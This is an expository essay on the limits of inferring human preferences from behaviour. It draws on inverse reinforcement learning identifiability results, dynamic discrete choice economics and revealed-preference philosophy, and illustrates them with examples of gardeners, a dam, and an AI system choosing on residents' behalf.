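Machine learning researchers often try to remove the ambiguity by assuming that rewards depend on the state and not on the action. This works for the two gardeners because it rules out a reward for walking. Kang states that, in general, such rewards are identifiable up to a constant exactly when only a constant $\Phi$ makes $\Phi(s)-\beta E[\Phi(s')|s,a]$ independent of the action. An autonomous state violates this condition, since any function of the river level also makes that expression independent of the action. The assumption thus removes ambiguity about the places a person can walk to, but not about the river.

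Adversarial IRL, a well-known method that trains one network to tell expert behaviour from imitations, is designed to separate the part of an action's appeal that is reward from the part that is shaping. Kang shows that it succeeds only if rewards depend on the state alone, nothing in the environment is random, the states are suitably connected, and training reaches an exact optimum. An environment with a river that varies with the rain fails the second condition.

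A known end date can also help. As the end approaches, later rewards matter less, and the change in a person's behaviour helps to separate what they enjoy now from what they are working towards. Cao and colleagues prove that this can identify a reward that stays the same over time, if the value of the final state is known and the person's possible action sequences produce at least as many independent patterns of time spent in each state as there are states. If planting doesn't affect the river, the expected time at high water is the same for every sequence of plantings, so the second condition fails.

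### What demonstrations and comparisons leave open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) describes how ambiguous a reward function would remain given unlimited data of several kinds, including the demonstrations used in IRL. It allows the reward to depend on the next state as well, so more reward functions fit the same behaviour. If late planting leads to a mild or a frosty winter with equal probability, a gardener who gets 10 from mild winters and 0 from frosty ones plants exactly like one who gets 0 from mild winters and 10 from frosty ones, since both average 5. Noisy demonstrations leave open both this redistribution of reward between possible next states and potential shaping.

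Demonstrations also reveal less about the rewards of events that never occur in them. A noisy person eventually tries everything within reach, so their demonstrations leave rewards completely unconstrained only for transitions they can't reach. A person who always acts optimally may avoid many places they could reach. If such a gardener never goes to the old mill, we can infer only that its reward is too low to make the trip worthwhile, which sets an upper limit. The reward of an outcome that only a future AI system could bring about has no limit in either direction, because nobody in the data could reach it or turn it down.

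Developers can also ask a person which of two trajectories (sequences of states and actions) is better. Skalse and colleagues assume that the person's answers follow the noisy choice model with a known noise level, and that the person compares all possible trajectory fragments, including single steps and empty fragments. Under these assumptions, unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every transition except impossible ones, with no remaining ambiguity from potential shaping or a free constant.

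The two gardeners show why. The first prefers a day spent in the garden to a day's walk to it by 3, and the second prefers the walk by 7. Neither ever faces this choice, because the two days begin in different places. Similarly, asking Karl and Vera to compare a spring of high water with a spring of low water could distinguish them. These comparisons can reveal differences that choices don't, because people can judge outcomes they can't bring about.

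Much of this depends on which fragments people compare. If they see only complete trajectories from the usual starting states, their comparisons can't rule out shaping by any $\Phi$ that is equal at all the starting states. When every example starts at the house, the two gardeners agree on the total for each example, because $\Phi(\text{house})$ is zero, so an observer still can't tell them apart.

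The result also depends on people making mistakes in the way the model assumes. Someone who always answers correctly reveals only the order of the totals. Skalse and colleagues prove that error-free comparisons of fragments always leave the scale of the rewards undetermined and, in some environments, much more. Errors at known rates reveal how strong preferences are, as they did for planting. Comparisons between lotteries over trajectories reveal relative strengths even without errors. Real judges may not err as the model assumes, and Skalse and colleagues list such mismatches, along with limited data, as future work.

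### When the ambiguity is harmless

Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on how the learned reward will be used. By Skalse and colleagues' test, the data are sufficient for a given use if any two reward functions that would produce the same data always lead to the same decision in that use, even if the reward itself remains unknown.

If the data is Vera's planting record, a robot that takes over her planting passes this test, and a system that sets the releases fails it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) makes a related distinction between imitating people and finding out what they want. Whether the inferred preferences are the real ones matters only in the second case.

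Most kinds of data that Skalse and colleagues study determine the reward function well enough for a system to compute an optimal policy for the environment the data came from. Error-free comparisons are an exception, because a ranking alone doesn't determine the best choice under risk. For demonstrations, the guarantee no longer holds if the environment changes. Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards can depend on the next state, a reward function that fits the old environment perfectly can imply any average reward for each action whose consequences have changed.

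The frost example shows how this happens and why some cases are less bad than the theorem suggests. Suppose an AI system warms the soil and raises the chance of a mild winter from 50 to 60 percent. The gardener with rewards of 10 for mild winters and 0 for frosty ones now averages 6, and the one with 0 and 10 averages 4. Rewards of 480 and −470 also average 5 in the old environment, but they average 100 in the new one. The new average can take any value only if rewards can be arbitrarily extreme. If we know that rewards lie between 0 and 10, the new average must lie between 4 and 6, so a small change in the odds causes only a small error. The possible error grows with the AI system's control, and if the system can guarantee a mild winter, the average can be anything from 0 to 10 and the old data are no help.

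### People who discount unevenly

All these results assume exponential discounting, in which a reward $t$ steps away is weighted by $\beta^t$. Research on human behaviour suggests that hyperbolic discounting, with weights such as $1/(1+kt)$, fits people better. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) extends the analysis to people who discount hyperbolically.

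Skalse and Abate give the example of a person deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of $-1$, exercising at the next step has a reward of $-16$, and enjoying the benefits a step later has a reward of $30$. With $k=1$, the whole plan looks worthwhile at the start because its value is $-1-16/2+30/3=1$. Once the person has joined, exercising looks like a bad idea because its value is now $-16+30/2=-1$. A "resolute" person joins and exercises anyway, a "naive" one joins and then goes home, and a "sophisticated" one never joins because they foresee that they wouldn't exercise.

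When naive or sophisticated people choose noisily, their behaviour again provably leaves one number per state undetermined, in a modified form of potential shaping. The consequences are worse than before. Suppose a second sophisticated person pays the same fee, but exercise has an immediate downside of only 2 for them and later benefits worth only 2. After joining, they value exercise at $-2+2/2=-1$, as the first person does, so the two stay away from the gym equally often, even though their choices are noisy.

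Suppose an AI system is designed to help them act on steadier preferences, with an exponential discount factor of 0.9. Once they have joined, exercising is worth $-16+27=11$ to the first person and $-2+1.8=-0.2$ to the second. Encouraging them to exercise would benefit the first person but waste the second's time, and the system can't tell from their behaviour which person is which.

Skalse and Abate prove that this is the normal case. They consider tasks of limited length with at least one "controllable" state, meaning one that the person's actions can make more or less likely to be reached. In any such task, for every reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour but a different optimal policy under exponential discounting. The only exception is when the exponential discount factor equals the weight the person gives to a reward one step away, which is one half in the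 gym example.

This ambiguity concerns things the person does control, so it adds to the one in the dam example. Because of it, knowing how Alice discounts the future would not be enough to work out how much she cares about the paper she put off writing. We would also need to assume something about when the paper's costs and benefits arrive.

### The same problem in economics

Economists encountered this problem in dynamic discrete choice, their model of people who repeatedly choose among a few options while considering future consequences. Kang proved that economics and inverse reinforcement learning use the same model, so terms from one field can be translated into the other.

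| Inverse reinforcement learning | Dynamic discrete choice |
|---|---|
| reward | per-period payoff |
| policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ | conditional choice probability |
| $Q(s,a)$ | choice-specific value |
| preference for varied behaviour | random preference shocks |
| free function $v(s)$ | unknown payoff of a reference action |
| autonomous state | exogenous state variable |
| use in a changed environment | counterfactual |

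Exogenous state variables are common in economic data. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan, 2021) gives a market's population and input prices as examples. A shopkeeper's decisions can show how a town's growth affects whether a bigger shop is worthwhile, but not whether the shopkeeper would like to live in a bigger town.

John Rust showed in 1994 that choices alone don't identify these models. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) showed that an economist also has to fix the discount factor, the distribution of the random shocks, and the person's present and future payoffs from one reference action. The data then determine all the other payoffs uniquely. Under any other assumptions about these quantities, a different set of payoffs fits the same data.

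Magnac and Thesmar also show that when choices have lasting effects and people plan ahead, the data no longer reveal the difference in immediate payoff between two options, as they do for one-off choices. Suppose the reference action is leaving the beds empty. The data then reveal the difference in total payoff between planting and leaving the beds empty this year, if in either case the gardener leaves them empty next year and then does what is best. They don't reveal how much of that difference the gardener enjoys this year and how much comes from having better soil later.

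Recent work tries to replace arbitrary assumptions with ones that economic theory supports. Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026), in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, count one missing equation for each state and one more for the discount factor. They replace some of the missing equations with general assumptions, such as that a payoff rises with profitability. For one group of farmers in Story County, Iowa, this assumption alone placed the discount factor between 0.681 and 0.848, whereas most studies assume a value between 0.9 and 0.99. The method needs a theory about what people want, and although economists have good reason to assume that farmers like profit, no comparable theory predicts whether Vera likes a full river.

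### Which predictions survive

Economists often want to predict what people would do under a new policy, and they can make some of these predictions without knowing the payoffs. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) derives the exact conditions under which this is possible. A prediction is safe if every payoff function that fits the data leads to it.

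Behaviour after a subsidy of a known amount passes this test. So does behaviour after an option is removed, provided the rest of the environment stays the same. In both cases, two payoff functions that differed by potential shaping before the change still differ by the same shaping afterwards. A subsidy that covers a percentage of some cost generally fails, because its size depends on the unknown cost. Giving one group the payoffs of another also generally fails. Changing the transition probabilities between states generally fails too, because a difference that was pure shaping under the old probabilities may not be pure shaping under the new ones.

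The errors can be large. Kalouptsidi and colleagues simulated firms entering and leaving a market, then estimated the model on the false assumption that running a firm has no fixed costs. The estimated model fitted the firms' behaviour perfectly, but only because its estimates of the cost of entry and the value of a closed firm's assets were both too high. When the researchers added a percentage subsidy for entry, the model predicted that firms would repeatedly enter and leave to collect it.

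Kalouptsidi and colleagues found the same pattern in data on American farmland. An earlier model had assumed that some of the costs of switching between crops and other uses were zero. They used the resale price of land to measure the value of owning a field in a given state, which is evidence about the missing $v(s)$, and rejected that assumption. The models with and without the assumption predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns, but they predicted responses in opposite directions to a rise in the cost of replanting, similar to a tax on fertiliser.

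Kalouptsidi and colleagues find that many predictions become unique under the specific functional forms economists usually assume, if those forms are correct. Hao and colleagues describe a more cautious approach by Kalouptsidi, Kitamura, Lima and Souza-Rodrigues (2026), who use weaker restrictions on payoffs and get a range of possible results rather than one.

An AI system that takes over a river changes how the river's states follow one another, which is one of the risky cases. If planting has no lasting effects, we can still predict what Vera would plant under any schedule of releases, because each spring is a separate choice whose payoff differences we know. If planting changes the soil, this prediction can fail. Even when we can predict behaviour correctly, we may not be able to tell whether a person is better off. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that identifying welfare, the total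 value people get, requires everything that identifying behaviour requires, and sometimes more.

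## Do people have definite preferences over outcomes they could never choose?

So far, every derivation has assumed that each resident has a utility for every combination of release and planting, including the part that never shows in what they plant. Karl loves a full river because we invented him that way, but we can't assume that a real person has a definite preference. If none of their choices could ever depend on how they rank two releases, perhaps there is no ranking to learn. Economists and philosophers have argued over this kind of doubt since the 1930s.

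### Samuelson's consistency test

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson set out to rid economics of utility, which most of his colleagues thought nobody could measure. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) recounts that he wanted to derive the theory of consumer demand from restrictions on observable choices alone. His basic restriction was that choices should be consistent. Someone who buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another should not, on a different occasion, buy the second when they could have afforded the first.

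Suppose a shopper spends 12 euros a week on bread and cheese. In the first week a loaf costs 1 euro and a cheese costs 2, and the shopper buys 2 loaves and 5 cheeses. In the second week the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys 5 loaves and 2 cheeses. Each basket costs 12 euros in the week it is bought, but would cost only 9 in the other week. So each week the shopper turns down the other week's basket even though it is cheaper. No fixed ranking in which more food is better can explain both purchases.

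Another shopper buys more of whatever is cheap, taking 8 loaves and 2 cheeses in the first week and 2 loaves and 8 cheeses in the second. Each basket would have cost 18 euros in the other week, which the shopper couldn't afford. These purchases are consistent, but they don't show which basket the shopper prefers, because the shopper could never choose between them. An experimenter could find out by offering a free choice between the two.

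In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended the new theory with a condition on longer chains of purchases, which made it equivalent to the old one based on preferences. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases. Economists now fit such functions to observed choices and use them to predict choices from menus they haven't observed. This works for the second shopper, because the two baskets could appear on one menu. The resident's menus never contain two releases, so later planting can't confirm or refute any prediction about releases from a utility function fitted to the resident's planting.

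### Preference as choice, and choice as evidence

Beck separates two claims that people call "revealed preference". One is that a preference is just a pattern in choice, so saying that someone prefers X to Y only means that they would choose X in certain circumstances where Y is available. The other is that a preference is a state of the person, and their choices are evidence of it. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, call these two kinds of preference "behavioural" and "mental", and argue that economists need the mental kind to discuss how well off people are.

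The usual objection to the first reading is that choices also depend on beliefs. Beck borrows an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, in which Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi because he thinks it is avocado cream. If his choice were his preference, he would prefer wasabi. *In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) replies that such cases only force defenders of the theory to accept a limited role for mental states. They can describe Sam's options as he saw them and still identify his preferences with his choices.

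This repair doesn't help with unavailable options, because the resident has no false beliefs about the river and still never chooses a release. Yet people seem to have plenty of preferences about outcomes they can't choose. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example of Marty, who may have preferred that Hillary Clinton win in 2008, that Apple's shares double in value, or that no hurricane strike Puerto Rico. Rubinstein and Salant mention preferring one season to another. If preferences were patterns in actual choices, Marty would have no preference about hurricanes, and Vera's and Karl's preferences would not differ, even if Karl were cheerful every wet spring and miserable every dry one.

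An economist can accept this and say that "preference" is a technical term. Beck points out that she could still tell a waiter she prefers red wine and mean something about her own mind, as long as she keeps the two uses apart. That position is reasonable for someone who only wants to predict purchases, but an AI system that chooses a release on Karl's behalf needs to know what he prefers in the everyday sense, as a fact about his mind.

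### Payoffs that no player chose between

Even the technical use of "preference" causes problems in game theory, because a player's payoffs rank outcomes that differ in what other players do. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, uses this to argue that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference altogether. In his view, they turned a fair demand that economics be testable into a ban on mentioning subjective states. Hausman (2015), in *Taking the Prisoner's Dilemma seriously*, gives a simple example. The payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma represent each player as preferring the outcomes in which the other cooperates to those in which the other defects, even though neither player ever gets to choose what the other does.

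In the version of the prisoner's dilemma in Lehtinen's *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory* (2011), Adam and Eve each play Dove (cooperate) or Hawk (defect). Hawk gives a payoff 1 higher than Dove, whatever the other player does. Adam doesn't know Eve's move, so he is choosing between two gambles on it. He never gets to choose between both playing Dove and both playing Hawk, although he would take the first if he could.

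A player's move can also mislead an observer about what the player prefers. In another of Lehtinen's games, the first player goes left or right, and the second player then picks the final outcome. The outcomes on the left are worth 2 and 0 to the first player, and those on the right are worth 3 and 0. The second player prefers the outcome worth 2 on the left and the one worth 0 on the right, so the first player goes left. An observer who inferred that the first player likes the resulting outcome best would be wrong, because the first player prefers the outcome worth 3.

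Lehtinen's most extreme case, taken from Hausman's *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference* (2005), involves Darcy and Elizabeth from *Pride and Prejudice*. Darcy decides whether to propose, and if he does, Elizabeth accepts or refuses. His payoff is 3 if she accepts, 1 if she refuses and 2 if he never asks. Lehtinen concludes that choices can't define Darcy's preference between being accepted and being refused, because Darcy can't make Elizabeth's choice for her, even in principle.

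This is right about definitions, but choices could still give strong evidence of what Darcy wants. Suppose he would propose if he were sure she would accept, and stay silent if he were sure she would refuse. Then he prefers acceptance to silence and silence to refusal, so if his preferences are consistent, he prefers acceptance to refusal. This inference works because silence leads to the same result whatever Elizabeth would have answered.

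Ray and Zhou (2000), in *Game Theory via Revealed Preferences*, overlook such links when they conclude that nobody can ever recover a player's preference between outcomes that the player can't switch between alone. They imagine an observer who sees how people play every smaller version of a game made by cutting branches. In Darcy's game, the observer would see both halves of the chain by watching play with the refusal cut and then with the acceptance cut. Their conclusion does hold at the dam, because the resident only compares plantings under the same release, and no chain of such comparisons leads from one release to another.

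### Binmore's defence

The game theorist Ken Binmore defends the first reading. He grants that players don't reveal their payoffs by playing the game, but says the payoffs come from other decision problems, in which the player faces no opponent. In a passage quoted by Lehtinen, Binmore imagines that Adam learns Eve's move before making his own. If Adam would play Hawk when Eve plays Dove, that outcome gets a larger payoff than the one where both play Dove. We then ask what he would do if Eve played Hawk. On this account, Hawk has the higher payoff because Adam would choose it, rather than the reverse.

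Both of Binmore's questions hold Eve's action fixed and vary Adam's. In the notation we used for the dam, they give the differences $U(h,a)-U(h',a)$, which leave out $f(a)$. These differences are enough to show that Adam will play Hawk, which is what Binmore wants to know. To learn how Adam ranks Eve's actions, we need him to choose between outcomes in which her action differs, such as both playing Dove and both playing Hawk. If the outcomes are sums of money, an experimenter can put them in two envelopes and let Adam take one. An engineer could similarly let the resident run the dam for a day.

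Darcy's case is harder because part of what he wants is for Elizabeth to accept him freely. An experimenter who let him pick her answer would be offering him a different outcome. Lehtinen makes a related point using Amartya Sen's example of a guest who takes an apple from a bowl of two but declines the only apple in a bowl of one. Binmore answers that the options need a fuller description, since taking the last apple is rude. Lehtinen replies that we only know to redescribe the options because we already know about etiquette. The choices alone don't show how the guest understood the options. A resident who had to press the button for a large release might refuse for the sake of neighbours with damp cellars, but still be delighted when heavy rain filled the river.

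For some outcomes, nobody could set up the choice. Suppose only a future AI system could bring back a fish that died out in the river a century ago. Binmore's decision problem then becomes hypothetical: the resident *would* choose to have the fish back if someone could offer it. Lehtinen accepts this as a way of saying what payoffs mean, but points out that it gives us no way to discover them. The hypothetical choice also undermines the first reading, because a claim about a choice nobody has made is a prediction, and if it is true, something about the resident must already make it true. For such outcomes, Binmore's defence therefore depends on preferences that exist before any choice, and choices are at best evidence of them.

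### Savage's imaginary acts

The statistician Leonard Savage also relied on impossible choices. In 1954 he showed how to derive a person's beliefs and utilities together from their preferences among *acts*, where an act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. Carrying an umbrella is an act that keeps you dry if it rains and burdens you needlessly if it doesn't. To compare outcomes, Savage used constant acts, which yield the same outcome in every state. You prefer one outcome to another if you prefer the constant act that yields the first to the constant act that yields the second.

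Many constant acts, which yield the same outcome in every state, are impossible. A constant act that yields a walk in the sunshine would have to do so even when it rains. If the state is the size of the release, an act that always yields a full river would have to do so even when the release is small. In a 1971 letter to Savage, the economist Robert Aumann raised a similar case, in which a man can enjoy hardly anything if his sick wife dies. Savage admitted that the difficulty was serious, but said he could imagine the wife dying medically and yet being restored to her husband in good health.

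Without these imaginary acts, choices reveal even less than we have assumed so far. Let $p(s)$ be the probability that a person gives to state $s$, and $u(x_s,s)$ their utility from the outcome $x_s$ that an act yields in that state. They choose the act with the highest value of

$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(x_s,s).$$

A person's choices stay the same if we multiply the utilities in each state by any positive number $k(s)$, add any amount $f(s)$, divide the probability of the state by $k(s)$, and rescale the probabilities to add up to one. Each $k(s)$ cancels, and the $f(s)$ terms add the same total to every act. The $f(s)$ is the same unidentified term as before. Because of $k(s)$, we also can't tell from the choices how likely the person thinks a state is and how much is at stake for them in it.

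Vera, for example, moved her planting to the terrace once the forecast probability of a large release reached one third. This showed that the right spot mattered twice as much to her after a large release, but only because we knew she believed the forecast. A gardener who cares equally about the spot after either release, but thinks the odds of a large release are twice what the forecast implies, would move at the same forecast probability. Economists usually avoid this problem by assuming that utility doesn't depend on the state, and Lehtinen quotes the economist Edi Karni's observation that choices can't refute that assumption.

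Binmore's *Rational Decisions* stresses that Savage thought it would be ridiculous to use his theory outside "small worlds", where one can always look before one leaps. Someone who has seen releases of every size may be in a small world when making choices about the river, but nobody is in one when the choice concerns things that an AI system has yet to invent.

### The wilderness that nobody visits

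Environmental economists have an everyday version of this problem. In 1967 John Krutilla pointed out that people can value a wilderness they will never visit, simply because they are glad that it exists. Economists call this *non-use value*. Suppose a person's utility is

$$m + v(x,q) + g(q),$$

where $q$ is the condition of the wilderness, $x$ is the number of trips they make to it, $v(x,q)$ is what those trips are worth to them, and $m$ is the money they have left. We set $v(0,q)$ to zero, so that $g(q)$ contains everything the wilderness is worth to someone who stays at home. The person can choose $x$ but not $q$, so $g(q)$ is $f(a)$ again, with the state of a forest in place of the release from a dam.

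Purchases can reveal the full value of a public good under *weak complementarity*, an assumption Karl-Göran Mäler introduced in 1974. It requires that there be some private good, such as trips, that the person stops buying at a high enough price, and that when they buy none of it, they don't care about the condition of the public good. In the formula above, this makes $g(q)$ a constant.

Suppose someone would take $10-p$ trips a year to a polluted lake if each trip cost them $p$ euros, and $14-p$ trips if the lake were clean. At a price of 14 euros they would stay at home in either case, and we assume they would then not care whether the lake was clean, so the polluted and clean lakes are worth the same to them at that price. Now we lower the price to the real cost of a trip, say 4 euros. The person gains the area under the demand curve above that price, which is $6^2/2=18$ euros for the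 polluted lake and $10^2/2=50$ euros for the clean one. Cleaning the lake is therefore worth 32 euros a year to them. If they would also pay 20 euros a year just to know that the lake was clean, cleaning it would be worth 52 euros, but they would take exactly the same trips.

The same assumption would give an answer at the dam. Suppose the residents can also leave their beds empty, which is worth 3 to Vera after either release. Her choices then show that her best planting beats empty beds by 3 after a small release and by 2 after a large one. If we assume she doesn't care about the river when she isn't gardening, the small release comes out better for her by 1, which is correct. Karl's choices show the same margins, so the small release comes out better for him by 1 too. But Karl loves the river whether he gardens or not, and the large release is actually better for him by 2. We can't tell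 from their choices which of them the assumption fits, because they would choose the same way whether or not it held.

Weak complementarity is quite plausible for some goods. For example, few people who never fly care how comfortable airport lounges are. It is least plausible for things like wildernesses, which people say they value for their own sake. Economists usually measure that value with surveys rather than observed choices. Donations to conservation groups are real choices and show that some people care, but one person's gift hardly changes what happens to a wilderness, so the size of the gift is a poor measure of what the wilderness is worth to them.

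### One person unsure, another certain

A thought experiment from AI alignment suggests that people can want different things even when they behave identically in everything they control. Alice doesn't know what her utility function is, so she assigns a probability to each of several candidates and maximises their weighted average. Bob knows that his utility function is that same weighted average. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 50 percent chance that harming a fish is as bad as losing 10 euros and a 50 percent chance that it doesn't matter at all, while Bob is certain that it is as bad as losing 5 euros. Both will pay up to 5 euros to spare a fish.

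If a moral philosopher proved that fish matter, Alice would start paying up to 10 euros, while Bob would carry on as before. An AI system that knew whether fish matter and wanted to help them should therefore treat them differently, but their behavior so far gives it no reason to.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that how Alice responds to moral information is a fact about her behaviour, which an AI system could learn. The system might have seen her learn something about morality before. Even watching her eat breakfast gives a sufficiently capable observer some information about her brain, and so about what she would do in other situations. A system that was unsure how she would respond would also tend to create situations in which she learned moral facts. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out a simpler difference, that Alice will look for information about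 her utility function and Bob will not.

One answer to Shah is that Alice may be unable to find out more, for instance because nobody she could ask knows the answer. She then has no reason to look, and the difference Shah points to disappears. Christiano's reply still holds, because it treats Alice as a physical system whose reactions an observer can predict, even if they have never occurred. It also applies to the dam better than Shah's does. Karl has no more reason than Vera to investigate the releases, since neither can change them. But Karl's brain differs from Vera's, and he would answer differently if asked which release he wanted. On this view, his preference is as definite as the answer he would give.

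### Preferences made on the spot

A preference is more definite if people give the same answer however they are asked. Experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic began to publish in 1971 suggest that people often don't. Participants compared a likely small win with an unlikely large one, such as an 8 in 9 chance of 4 dollars and a 1 in 9 chance of 40 dollars. Many chose the likely win but set a higher selling price for the unlikely one. Slovic and others concluded that people often construct a preference when they need one, and that the result depends partly on how they are asked. The participants were judging simple bets that they could really have had, and people have much less information for judging an outcome that nobody has experienced or could offer.

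Beck discusses a related argument by Thoma about a woman who drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste, and tea the next to stay calm before an important meeting. To fit both choices into one consistent ranking, an economist has to assume she has preferences over finely described options, such as coffee on a day without a meeting. Thoma sees little evidence that people form such preferences before they decide. On the first day, the woman just wanted coffee and didn't think about meetings. Beck replies that this argument construes mental preferences too narrowly. If a preference is whatever state plays the right part in causing choices, people may have many preferences that they never consciously formed.

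Both of them could be right about different outcomes. The resident has lived through large and small releases, and would probably name the same favourite in a survey, over dinner or at the controls of the dam. If so, we can say that they already have the preference. For the two release schedules that differ only in how minerals move through the groundwater over a century, the resident's answer might well depend on who explained the schedules and which consequence came up first.

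We can write this by replacing $f(a)$ with $f(a,c)$, where $c$ stands for the conditions under which the person forms a judgment, including what they know, what they compare and who is asking. For some pairs of AI actions, the person would reach the same ranking under every reasonable $c$, and an AI system can treat that ranking as a preference it hasn't yet observed. If the ranking changes with $c$, there is no single true value to learn, however much data the system collects.

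A system could still learn a good deal about those other pairs, including which facts change the person's mind, which ways of asking they would accept as fair, and which older values they draw on when they meet something new. If people build new preferences from old ones in a regular way, as de Font-Reaulx argues, an observer could predict much of the result. But a system that controls the conditions under which the person answers can also steer them to any answer, so it would have to learn what they think of those conditions before relying on the answer.

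## Which further choices would reveal the missing preferences?

A resident's planting cannot show which release from the dam they want, but other choices might. If the resident gets even a small say over the dam, what they do with it can reveal a great deal about that preference. Watching what they do after moving to a different river reveals nothing about it.

### Watching the same person in several environments

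In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh divide the ambiguity of reward functions into two kinds. No experiment can remove *representational unidentifiability*, which covers only harmless changes, such as adding a constant to every reward or doubling them all. *Experimental unidentifiability* arises when two reward functions that differ by more than such changes produce the same behaviour in the environments observed so far. Observing behaviour in another environment may distinguish them.

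Their example is a walker in a maze who always takes the shortest route to a square $x$. The walker may care only about $x$, or may also like another square, $y$, and pass through it whenever that takes no extra steps. If an experimenter moves the walls so that $x$ is 11 steps away and $y$ only 4, a walker who heads for $y$ shows that they like it, and roughly how much compared with $x$.

Amin and Singh show how quickly an experimenter who can set up any environment could learn someone's rewards. They assume that rewards depend only on the state and that the person makes no mistakes. The experimenter first pairs up the states and lets the person either stay in a state or switch to its partner. The preferred state in each pair advances, as in a knockout tournament, until only the best is left. A second tournament finds the worst. For every other state, the person then chooses between staying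 there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best state otherwise. The experimenter halves the range of possible $\alpha$ after each choice to find where the person is indifferent. If that happens when $\alpha$ is 0.3, the state is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Since one environment can hold all the pairs or gambles of a round, 1,024 states would take about ten environments for each tournament and ten more to place every state to within a thousandth.

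At the dam, such a tournament would pair a full river with a low one and let the resident switch between them. The experimenter would have to give the resident control over the river, which the resident lacks. Amin and Singh consider it unrealistic for an experimenter to have this much power over the environment, so they also study one who must choose from a fixed list of environments. Their method always picks the environment guaranteed to eliminate the most reward functions, and they prove that it needs only slightly more environments than the best possible strategy. They tested it on mazes of 100 squares, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the experimenter could only build walls. With a single maze, even the best of many attempts got the value of some square wrong by more than 5. But choosing the order of experiments well won't help if no environment on the list gives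 the resident any influence over the river.

People reveal more when they make mistakes at known rates. Cao and colleagues prove that observing such people in two environments can be enough to determine the reward up to a constant. Behaviour in one environment can't distinguish between rewards that differ only by potential shaping. But which changes to the reward count as shaping depends on where actions lead, so with two environments, only changes that count as shaping in both remain hidden.

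The two gardeners both walk from the house to the garden and stay there, one because they enjoy the garden and the other mainly because they love the walk. Suppose a bus now takes anyone who walks to the garden back to the house the same evening. The first gardener would lose 1 on each walk and never get to spend a day in the garden, so they stay at home. The second gains 8 from each walk and goes every day.

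To state the condition in general, let a tilde mark the second environment. Cao and colleagues call two environments "value-distinguishing" if

$$w(s)-\beta E[w(s')|s,a]=\tilde w(s)-\tilde\beta\tilde E[\tilde w(s')|s,a]$$

can hold for all states and actions only when $w$ or $\tilde w$ is constant. The left side is a change to the reward that behaviour in the first environment can't reveal, and the right side is one that behaviour in the second can't reveal. Discount factors can also provide the contrast, if the observer sees a patient and an impatient person who have the same reward function. Two environments that barely differ may meet the condition and still be of little use, because small errors in the estimated choice frequencies then become large errors in the reward.

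### Why more rivers do not help

Suppose an observer follows the resident to any number of dams. Each dam $e$ has its own probabilities for how the river level $z$ changes, and the resident may have a different discount factor $\beta_e$ there, but the resident's actions don't affect $z$ at any dam. We can show that if an amount $g(z)$ is added to the reward, the observer can't detect it from the resident's choices at any of these dams.

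At a single dam, adding $g(z)$ raises the value of every action by the same total, so behaviour doesn't change. The same is true at every other dam, because the resident's actions don't affect the river. The total, $G_e(z)$, differs between dams because it depends on how the river changes and on $\beta_e$, but $g$ is the same throughout. Observations from any number of dams therefore place no constraint on $g(z)$.

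No two of these dams are value-distinguishing either. If we put $w=G_1$ and $\tilde w=G_2$ into the condition, both sides equal $g(z)$, and neither $G_1$ nor $G_2$ is constant unless $g$ is.

Karl's love of a full river adds 18.3 to his expected total utility if his river is high now and 11.7 if it is low. On a less steady river, whose level is a fresh coin toss every year, it adds 16.5 and 13.5. On either river, Karl gets the same amount wherever he plants, so he still plants like Vera. An AI system could try every release schedule that doesn't depend on Karl's actions and still not learn which one he wants.

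### When the other side responds

Economists face a related problem when they infer the payoffs of firms that compete over time. *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* (Liu and Lin, 2026) works out which observations would reveal a firm's payoffs, including the part that depends on what a rival does. Each situation yields linear equations for the unknown payoffs. The payoffs can be identified up to a constant when the number of independent equations, called the *rank*, is one less than the number of payoffs.

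If there are $M$ market states and $B$ rival actions, and the payoffs can be anything, the observer needs at least two different laws for how the market changes and at least

$$\frac{MB-1}{M-1}$$

different rival policies, rounded up. More of one cannot make up for too few of the other. With ten possible releases, five soil conditions and residents who plant before they learn the release, an AI system would have to follow at least 13 release policies.

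This is consistent with the result about autonomous states, because a firm can influence its rival's later actions even though it doesn't choose them. Entering a market today changes the state of the market tomorrow, and the rival's policy depends on that state. Liu and Lin show that a payoff that is the same for all of the firm's own actions can affect its behaviour only through this delayed influence. In their equations, such a payoff is multiplied by $P_a-P_0$, the difference between the next-state probabilities after action $a$ and after a reference action. If the firm's actions had no effect on the state, this difference would be zero under every rival policy, and the equations could never reach the required rank.

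Some influence may still not be enough, for example when the state consists of the level of demand and everyone's most recent actions. Liu and Lin prove that observations under any two laws of this kind leave at least as many numbers undetermined as there are levels of demand, and only one of those numbers is the harmless constant.

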